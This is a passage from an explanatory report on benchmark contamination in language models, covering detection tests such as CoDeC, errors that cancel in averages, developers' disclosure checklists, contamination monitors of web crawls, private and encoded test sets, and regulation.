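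If the extra question lowers the model's confidence on 850 out of 1,000 questions, the score is 85%. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as strong evidence of contamination, scores below 60% as no evidence, and scores in between as unclear. They also recommend comparing several models on the same benchmark, because highly varied collections of text can score up to 60% even when they are new to a model. The test takes little computation and gives stable results with as few as 100 questions. But it requires the probabilities the model assigns to the question's tokens, which companies often don't provide for closed models.

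In the main experiment, Zawalski and colleagues used models whose training data is public. CoDeC ranked a dataset the model had trained on above one it hadn't 99.9% of the time, compared with 78.5% for Min-K% and 89.6% for the compression method. This was easier than a real audit, though, because the training datasets were mostly large collections such as Wikipedia and scientific papers, while the unseen ones were mostly benchmarks, recent books and news. Some of the separation could therefore reflect the kind of text rather than whether the model had trained on it. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers fine-tuned four models on datasets of both kinds, and CoDeC's scores consistently rose above 90%.

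*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested CoDeC under harder conditions. It used four sources from the Pythia models' training data, each with a part that the models had trained on and a very similar part that they hadn't. Across four model sizes, CoDeC flagged all 32 cases, including the 16 that the models hadn't trained on, so it didn't distinguish seen text from unseen text in this test.

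That test requires more than the CoDeC paper claims, because the paper states that a high CoDeC score can also come from training on closely related data. The result still matters for benchmarks with a public training split, where a high CoDeC score on the test split can mean that the model trained on the test questions or only on the permitted training split.

CoDeC can sometimes distinguish training on a benchmark's training split from training on its test split. Qwen 2.5's developers included the GSM8K training split in their data and removed questions that overlapped heavily with the test split. The smallest version that Zawalski and colleagues list, with 1.5 billion parameters, had CoDeC scores of 100% on the training split and 27% on the test split after instruction training. But the 72-billion-parameter version scored only 45% on the training split. If it trained on the same data,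 anyone applying the usual thresholds would wrongly conclude that it hadn't seen that split.

Large models generally had lower scores. Zawalski and colleagues think this is because they rely less on memorised patterns. That may be right, but it also makes a low score for a frontier model weak evidence that the model never saw the benchmark. The method can also give misleadingly high scores. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset, apparently because its training for chat and reasoning had made it poor at continuing ordinary text.

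Zarzecki and colleagues also tested a method called LLM Dataset Inference, which combines several measures of familiarity and compares the benchmark with similar text that the model can't have seen. It was right in 28 of the 32 Pythia cases. On the larger OLMo 2 models, it wrongly flagged the training splits of MMLU and DROP at all three model sizes, probably because the training and test splits differ in style or difficulty. The method works only if the unseen text closely matches the benchmark, and such text is hard to find for a finished public test.

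Three detection methods gave correct results in 201 of 335 trials (60%) across 25 models. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that these tests can't replace disclosure of the training data. Even a correct detection would not measure how much the benchmark score is inflated, since a model can get a question wrong despite having seen it in training, or get it right without relying on memorisation. A high score on a detection test is more useful as a reason to pay for rewritten or new questions.

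### Errors that cancel in an average

Most of these checks end by comparing two averages. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* that this can hide large errors on individual questions. They study methods that try to stop a contaminated model from reproducing memorised solutions by changing how it selects words. Researchers usually judge such a method by how close the corrected model's average score is to that of a clean model, which was not trained on the test.

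Here is an invented test with four questions. The figures are each model's chance of answering correctly:

| Question | Clean model | Corrected model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | +60 |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | −60 |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The averages match, so the correction looks perfect. In fact, the model still benefits from a memorised answer to question 1, and the correction has damaged its ability to answer question 2. Hou and colleagues take the size of each difference before averaging, so that a gain can't offset a loss:

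average error = (60 + 60 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 30 points

To test this on a real benchmark, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 660 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions and used 50 attempts per question to estimate the model's chance of answering correctly. A correction method called LNE-blocking brought the average score to within about 2 points of the clean model's, but only because two larger errors mostly cancelled out. It left 10.4 points of inflation in place and removed 8.4 points of real ability, so the average error per question was 18.8 points. Chance alone would produce an error of about 4 points, because two sets of 50 attempts by the same clean model differed by that much per question.

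For their final measure, Hou and colleagues group the questions by how often the clean model solves them, and give each group equal weight. Without this weighting, a "correction" that makes a weak model fail every question would get a fairly good average, because it is exactly right on the many questions the model fails anyway. On the weighted measure, LNE-blocking's error was 29.3 points, barely better than the 32.6 points with no correction. Hou and colleagues' own method did best, but its error was still 19.1 points.

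An evaluator can't calculate these errors for a released model, because there is no clean version to compare it with. Errors that cancel out don't affect an estimate of one model's total score on one test. But they may not cancel out on another benchmark, so getting one average right doesn't show that a method can correct others.

The same problem affects tests with rewritten questions. Suppose a model has memorised 20 of 100 questions, and its accuracy on those falls from 95% to 45% when someone changes the answers. If the rewritten versions of the other 80 are slightly easier than the originals, and accuracy on them rises from 70% to 82.5%, the average is 75% both times and shows no sign of memorisation. An evaluator who runs each version 20 times and compares the results question by question would find a group of questions that the model nearly always got right in the original version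 but gets wrong about half the time in the rewritten one.

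## What developers must publish for outsiders to check a score

Tests of a finished model can suggest that it memorised a benchmark, but they can't show what the developer removed from the training data or which pages the search tools blocked. Only the developer has those records, so how much of a score outsiders can check depends on what the developer publishes.

Anyone can check some disclosures with public files and a little computing. Others require an outside auditor who is allowed to inspect the developer's private data and logs. Even an auditor has to take the developer's word for a few things, because the auditor sees only the files the developer provides and nobody can rerun a past web search on the web as it was then.

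### A checklist for training data

| What to publish | Why it matters | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The name, version and split of every benchmark in the scan | A scan for one benchmark is no evidence about another | Any reader, by comparing the list with the published scores |
| The training stages and datasets scanned, including those of any base model | The leak may be in a stage that nobody scanned | An auditor, or anyone if the data is public |
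| The matching method and all its settings | The settings determine what counts as a match | Any reader can judge them, but only an auditor can confirm that the developer used them |
| The number of distinct questions matched in each benchmark | This limits how much the matched leaks can have raised the score | An auditor, or anyone if the unfiltered data is public |
| What the developer removed, and which matches it kept | A leak that stayed in the data can still raise the score | An auditor, or anyone if the removal log is public |
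| Recall on planted copies, for each type of change | Finding no matches means little if the filter misses paraphrases | Anyone with the filter's code, otherwise an auditor |

An auditor can compare the list of scanned files with the training logs, but has to trust that the logs are complete.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) shows why developers need to publish a list of the benchmarks they scanned for. The paper describes a small model that detects attempts to manipulate AI systems. Its developers filtered the training data against only four test sets, all their own. After training, they searched the data for the other benchmarks they were reporting and found overlap with 21.3% of the test prompts in the Aegis-2.0 benchmark and 27.1% of those in a Russian set. Of Aegis-2.0's 1,964 prompts, 176 appeared in the training data word for word. Before that search, the developers could truthfully have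 said they had decontaminated their data, even though they had not filtered it against either of these benchmarks.

The settings should include the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, because n is often a number of tokens. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred model, describes a scan with the decon tool and n = 8. The model's own tokeniser averages 1.86 tokens per Arabic word, so eight tokens are about 4.3 words. With cl100k, which OpenAI made for GPT-4, the average is 4.17, so eight tokens are fewer than two words. The tool would then start checking a document whenever it found a common pair of words.

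The Jais 3 scan also looks up an 8-token n-gram only at every third token, so it is guaranteed to catch a copied run only if the run is at least 8 + 3 − 1 = 10 tokens long, or between five and six Arabic words. Readers can calculate this only because the report gives the n-gram length, the interval and the tokeniser.

The total number of removed examples is much more useful with a breakdown by dataset. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, lists the number removed from each fine-tuning dataset. A general chat dataset lost 1.27% of its examples, while a multilingual dataset lost 17.41% (60,367 of 346,751). A footnote attributes most of the high rate to false positives, which are common in multilingual data. That may be right, but readers would need a random sample of the removed examples to confirm it.

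These counts also don't show how many questions leaked from any one benchmark. *MultiSynt/MT* gives matches for each benchmark but, like Gowtham and colleagues, compares them with the size of the corpus instead of the size of the benchmark.

### A checklist for search

| What to publish | Why it matters | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The blocklist, its date and the matching rule | Readers can test whether the list would have blocked a known copy | Any reader |
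| The search service, the token limit, network access for code, and the tools the list covered | A leak can come through a tool that the list doesn't cover | An auditor |
| Transcripts, or at least the addresses the model opened for each question | Others can look for leaks that the developer's review missed | Any reader if they are public, otherwise an auditor |
| The number of flagged and confirmed cases, and the reviewer's recall | These show how often blocking failed and how many leaks probably remain | An auditor |
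| The rescoring rule | On the same transcripts, different rules can give noticeably different scores | Any reader can judge it |
| The score before and after correction | The difference is the size of the correction | An auditor, or any reader with the transcripts and grades |

Only the developer knows how many times it ran the test. If it ran the test five times and published the best result, the transcripts from that run would look normal. Registering the run with an auditor beforehand would make this kind of selection harder to hide.

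### Three disclosures compared

The next table applies both checklists to three disclosures: the HLE section and blocklist appendix in Anthropic's June 2026 system card, the decontamination section of *K2-Horizon*, and the decontamination appendix of *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*. A dash means the item is outside the scope of those pages.

| Item | Anthropic, HLE | K2-Horizon | Nemotron 3.5 |
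|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | HLE, 2,500 questions | 208 scanned, 18 cleaned | 30, all named |
| Training stages scanned | – | "All our training data", with no breakdown by stage | Fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data only |
| Method and settings | – | Yes, except the tokeniser | Yes, including the judge's full prompt |
| Distinct questions matched | – | No, only pairs of a document and a question | A total, with details for a few benchmarks |
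| What was removed | – | Number of documents for each benchmark | Number of samples and the removal rule |
| Measured recall | – | No | Yes, for 13 types of change |
| Blocklist and matching rule | Both | – | – |
| Tools and limits | Tools and token limit, but not the search service | – | – |
| Transcripts | No | – | – |
| Flagged and confirmed cases | No | – | – |
| Rescoring rule | Confirmed cases count as wrong | – | – |
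| Scores before and after | Only after | – | – |

With the June card, readers can test any address against the blocklist. They can't check the effect of the transcript review, because Anthropic gives neither the number of confirmed cases nor the score before correction. On a test of 2,500 questions, each correct answer re-marked as wrong lowers the score by 0.04 points. Three confirmed cases would have lowered it by about 0.1 points, and 100 would have lowered it by 4 points.

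Most outsiders can't rerun the test either. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, and notes that even the result without tools can't be reproduced through its public interface because some problems exceed the one-hour limit. The public version, Fable 5, has the same weights but adds safeguards that block some requests. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 refused 9% of HLE's questions. Its score of 53% included answers from a weaker model that took over after refusals, so that score is a poor check on the published 59.0%.

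The HLE section also contains no evidence about leaks in training. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 had a several-page section called "Decontamination", but the June card has no section with that title.

*K2-Horizon* contains fewer measurements than the Nemotron report, but the K2 Team released much more of its data. Anyone can download 21.6 terabytes of the pre-training data and search it again with a lower threshold or for paraphrases. They can count the benchmark questions still in it, but the removed ones appear only in the team's removal log.

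Two large parts of the training data are harder to check. The K2 Team does not redistribute its multilingual data, which is about 1.9 trillion tokens. For the later training stages, it released the programs that generate the data but not the data itself. Those programs call language models and a web search service, so running them again would produce different text.

At least one other team, that of *Jais 3*, has rescanned part of K2-Horizon's midtraining data. It reused 50.4 billion tokens and screened them with a threshold of 0.8, slightly stricter than the K2 Team's 0.85. But K2-Horizon's own sources include Arabic data from the Jais project, so the check may not have been independent.

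The Nemotron appendix describes its method the most fully of the three. Someone with the same data could rebuild the filter from it, but might not get the same verdicts, because the judge is a commercial model that its maker can withdraw. Anthropic had this problem with the DRACO benchmark when the original judge, Gemini 3 Pro, was no longer available. The choice of judge can shift DRACO scores by 10 to 25 points. If NVIDIA published the judge's verdict on every pair it evaluated, outsiders could check the decisions without the model.

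*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* states in its appendix that the filter compares only problem statements, so it doesn't detect training data that shares a benchmark's answers or other files. The paper also doesn't name the eight benchmarks that had no matches, so a reader interested in one benchmark may not know whether its result was zero.

### Searching open training data

If the training data is public, outsiders can count matches themselves and don't need the developer's counts. But searching trillions of words takes a lot of computation, and an ordinary index of every n-gram would be far larger than the text.

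Infini-gram mini is a search engine that avoids this with an FM-index, a compressed, searchable form of the text. To build one, a program sorts every position in the text alphabetically by what follows it and stores the character just before each position. This sorting puts positions followed by the same phrase next to each other. A search starts from the last character of the phrase and works backwards one character at a time. Each step narrows the range of positions that still match, and the size of the final range is the number of times the phrase occurs. The number of steps depends on the length of the phrase, not the size of the corpus.

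The *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* is a public web page that uses the Infini-gram mini engine to look for 24 benchmarks in eight bodies of text. Six are 2025 crawls by Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly publishes copies of much of the web. The table gives the percentage of each benchmark's entries that the monitor classes as "dirty", or contaminated. Each crawl's name ends with the week of the year.

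| Benchmark | DCLM-baseline | Crawl 2025-18 | Crawl 2025-21 | Crawl 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 28.4% | 11.5% | 11.7% | 9.2% |
| GSM8K | 0.4% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 7.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 13.3% |
| SQuAD | 40.1% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 8.5% |
| GPQA | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| HLE | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SWE-bench | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The most striking figures are for GSM8K, whose rate rose from 0.7% to 74.2% and fell back to 7.3% within about two months. The crawl in week 21 probably picked up one or more pages that reproduce most of the benchmark. A model's exposure to GSM8K could therefore be negligible or enormous depending on the crawl, so a developer who states only that it trained on Common Crawl leaves out important information.

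If a developer trained on a whole crawl without filtering, these percentages estimate c in the inflation formula. Week 21's crawl could therefore have added up to 74 points to a GSM8K score, but the increase would be far smaller for a model that can already solve most grade-school problems.

Some of the matches are not leaks. DCLM-baseline was released in 2024, before HLE existed, so the 0.3% match can't come from copies of HLE. The matching HLE entries probably share a quotation or a standard problem with an older page. Under the monitor's instructions, contributors checking a reading-comprehension test search for its passage, so some of the SQuAD matches may also be as harmless as those for BoolQ.

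The monitor can also miss leaks. It searches for question text, so SWE-bench's zeros don't show whether the crawls contain the code that fixes each bug. The page doesn't define how much of an entry must match for it to count as dirty, and refers readers to an accompanying paper for the method.

Anyone can submit a new benchmark through a form on the page. This is useful for public benchmarks, but a private one would no longer be fully private once its owner uploaded it. The monitor also can't search data that companies don't publish, and the developers of most of the highest-scoring models don't publish theirs.

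### Re-auditing released logs

Published transcripts make a similar check possible for search. Han and colleagues released the complete logs of their tests of Perplexity's agents, so others can correct for the weaknesses of their simple address check. Someone could rerun it ignoring capitalization, or apply Anthropic's September blocklist to the same addresses and count how many more questions it flags. If the blocklist flagged another 50 HLE questions, a reader could read those transcripts to see whether the pages contained answers.

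Some of those pages may be gone, partly because Han and colleagues requested takedowns, so logs meant for auditing should include the text the agent retrieved. The logs also cover only agents from mid-2025, and auditing them reveals little about a newer model with a different search tool.

### Private test sets

A benchmark's owner can avoid many of these problems by keeping the questions private and running the tests itself. The ARC Prize Foundation publishes some of its ARC-AGI puzzles for practice and keeps others private. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the foundation reports state-of-the-art scores only on the private puzzles, to reduce the risk of contamination. When Anthropic found that it had trained Opus 4.5 on public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles, the private ones still gave a usable score.

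A hidden test set isn't fully hidden when the model runs on its developer's computers. ARC Prize has to send the tasks to the developer to test a commercial model, so it calls this set "semi-private". It requires every provider to agree not to retain the data, but outsiders can't verify that a provider keeps this promise, and ARC Prize can't verify it from its side of the connection either.

This problem became public in June 2026, when Anthropic required all users of Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on those terms, but offered to publish results if it could test without handing over the questions. Other testers also withheld their private prompts.

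The refusal protected the test set, but it left readers without a verified score at the model's launch. Retention doesn't mean that Anthropic would have trained on the tasks, but ARC Prize would have had to trust the company with them for 30 days, and a single leak could have spoiled the set for every later model. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported verified scores for a later Anthropic model of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

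Secret questions are also harder for others to criticise. OpenAI could find the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro because it could read them. For ARC-AGI-2, the ARC Prize Foundation had between two and ten people try each task, and kept only tasks that at least two of them solved. This is good evidence that the tasks are fair, but for the hidden tasks, readers have to trust the foundation's account.

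A private test set can also limit how many models people compare. In its September card, Anthropic reports results on LatchBio's private biology tests only for Claude models, because it did not run private benchmarks on GPT or Gemini.

Scores on a public test set and a hidden set of the same kind are more informative together, because a much lower score on the hidden set would suggest a leak. The legal AI company Harvey has both sets for its Legal Agent Benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 9.6% of the public tasks in Anthropic's run and 10.4% of the hidden tasks in Harvey's. These scores show no sign of inflation, although the two companies used different test software, which could hide a small effect.

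Keeping a benchmark private doesn't prevent a developer from training on similar tasks. *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, an article in The Decoder, describes results on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor far less on Witness than on the similar ARC-AGI-3. It did well on a puzzle with common mechanics but worse than its predecessor on one that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on puzzles of the same genre, but the results can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out broader gains in reasoning.

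### Questions released in encoded form

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) argues that private test sets make independent verification harder. It proposes publishing each question in a form that a model can answer but not learn from.

When a model reads a question, it computes lists of numbers called keys and values for every token in every layer. It uses these to write its answer, whereas training requires the tokens themselves. The benchmark's makers would therefore run the questions through a widely used "anchor" model and publish the answers in plain text, but only the keys, values and one other internal state for the questions. To test another model, an evaluator would first translate the keys, values and internal state into that model's format.

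The scheme requires that nobody can recover the questions without a lot of computation, and this looks difficult to achieve. In a standard model, the keys and values in the first layer depend only on each token and its position. If the anchor model's weights are public, someone could compute these keys and values for every token in the vocabulary and look up the question one token at a time. The makers would have to find a way to disguise the early layers without spoiling the answers. Evaluators would also need access to the internals of the model they are testing, which companies don't normally give for closed models.

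### Reasons for withholding, and partial remedies

Developers have legitimate reasons not to publish everything on the checklists. Their choice of training data is a trade secret. Copyright is another obstacle, since a company may believe that it can lawfully train on books but not distribute copies. Neither reason justifies withholding the filter's settings, its recall or the number of questions it matched, because these figures contain no protected text and reveal little about the rest of the data.

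A blocklist is more awkward to publish, because it can lead people to the answers. About half of the patterns in the June list name a particular page, project or author profile. On the day Anthropic published it, a Hacker News reader pointed out that it included a link to one of the forum's discussions. Future models may also learn the addresses if their training data includes the system card. The extra risk is probably modest, because anyone can find many of these pages with a search engine. Publishing the list also lets readers look for gaps in it.

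A developer that considers the risk too high could publish only the patterns for whole sites and give the rest to an auditor. It could also publish a hash of the complete list, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The auditor could later use the hash to confirm that the list is the one the developer had on the day of the test, but the hash wouldn't prove that the search tools used that list.

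Hashes can also help the owner of a private benchmark. The owner publishes a hash of every 13-word run in the questions, and developers hash their training data the same way. They can then remove any matches without receiving the questions. The method finds only exact copies, because changing one word produces an unrelated hash. It can also reveal which questions are in the test if they come from public sources, since someone could hash the text of exam websites and see which pages match. It therefore works best for questions that have never been online.

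Transcripts contain the questions and sometimes the answers, so publishing them can cause another leak. Han and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own release, which is on Hugging Face, where they had found the copied benchmarks. For commercial agents, they suggest publishing abstracts of the transcripts. Abstracts protect the questions but omit the retrieved text that would show whether a page contained the answer. A developer could instead publish the question numbers, the reviewer's verdicts and the addresses of harmless pages, and let an auditor read a random sample of full transcripts.

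An auditor with enough access could check nearly everything on the checklists, including the filter's recall on planted copies. Readers would then have to trust the auditor, whom the developer may have chosen and paid. Readers can better judge the audit if the auditor publishes the sample size, the method and any limits on access, because "an independent audit found no problems" could describe a week spent examining the full logs or an afternoon spent reading a summary.

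### What laws and reporting standards ask for

The law requires developers to publish very little of what outsiders need to check a score. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they obtained and filtered their training and test data, but it doesn't mention benchmark contamination. Developers must give this documentation to regulators on request but needn't publish it. They must publish a summary of their training content, which covers the main sources of data but not test questions found in them.

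The EU's voluntary code of practice, from July 2025, mentions keeping test data out of training, for example by respecting canary strings, as part of a rigorous evaluation of models that could pose systemic risks. Neither the code nor the EU's AI Act requires a developer to publish match counts, a search blocklist or the score before correction.

Researchers' recommendations are more specific, but they aren't binding. In their review of benchmarks, Bean and colleagues give designers a checklist that includes preparing for contamination, but it doesn't require developers to report anything. Han and colleagues ask developers to document their search filters and review process, report the results after correction, and provide full transcripts from open agents and abstracts from commercial ones. Anthropic's HLE section meets this standard except that it lacks the abstracts. Han and colleagues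 don't ask for the uncorrected score or the number of confirmed cases, so even if a developer followed all their recommendations, readers might not be able to tell how much the review changed.
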